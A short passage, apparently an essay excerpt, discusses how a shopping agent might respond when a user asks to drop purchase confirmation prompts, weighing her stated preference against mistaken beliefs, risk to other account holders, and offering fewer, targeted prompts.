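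The agent can ask the user how many purchases in 100 she thinks go wrong, show her the actual figure, and then ask whether she still wants to drop the prompts. If the figure changes her mind, her request came from a mistaken belief rather than a new preference. If it doesn't, and only her own money is at risk, the agent should follow her latest statement even if someone else would call it reckless. If the prompts also protect another person, such as the co-owner of an account, her consent isn't enough to drop them.

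A complacent shopper may still be right that the prompts should change. If she has stopped reading them, keeping all of them mostly wastes her time. The agent could offer to ask only about new sellers and expensive items, since she might read those prompts.
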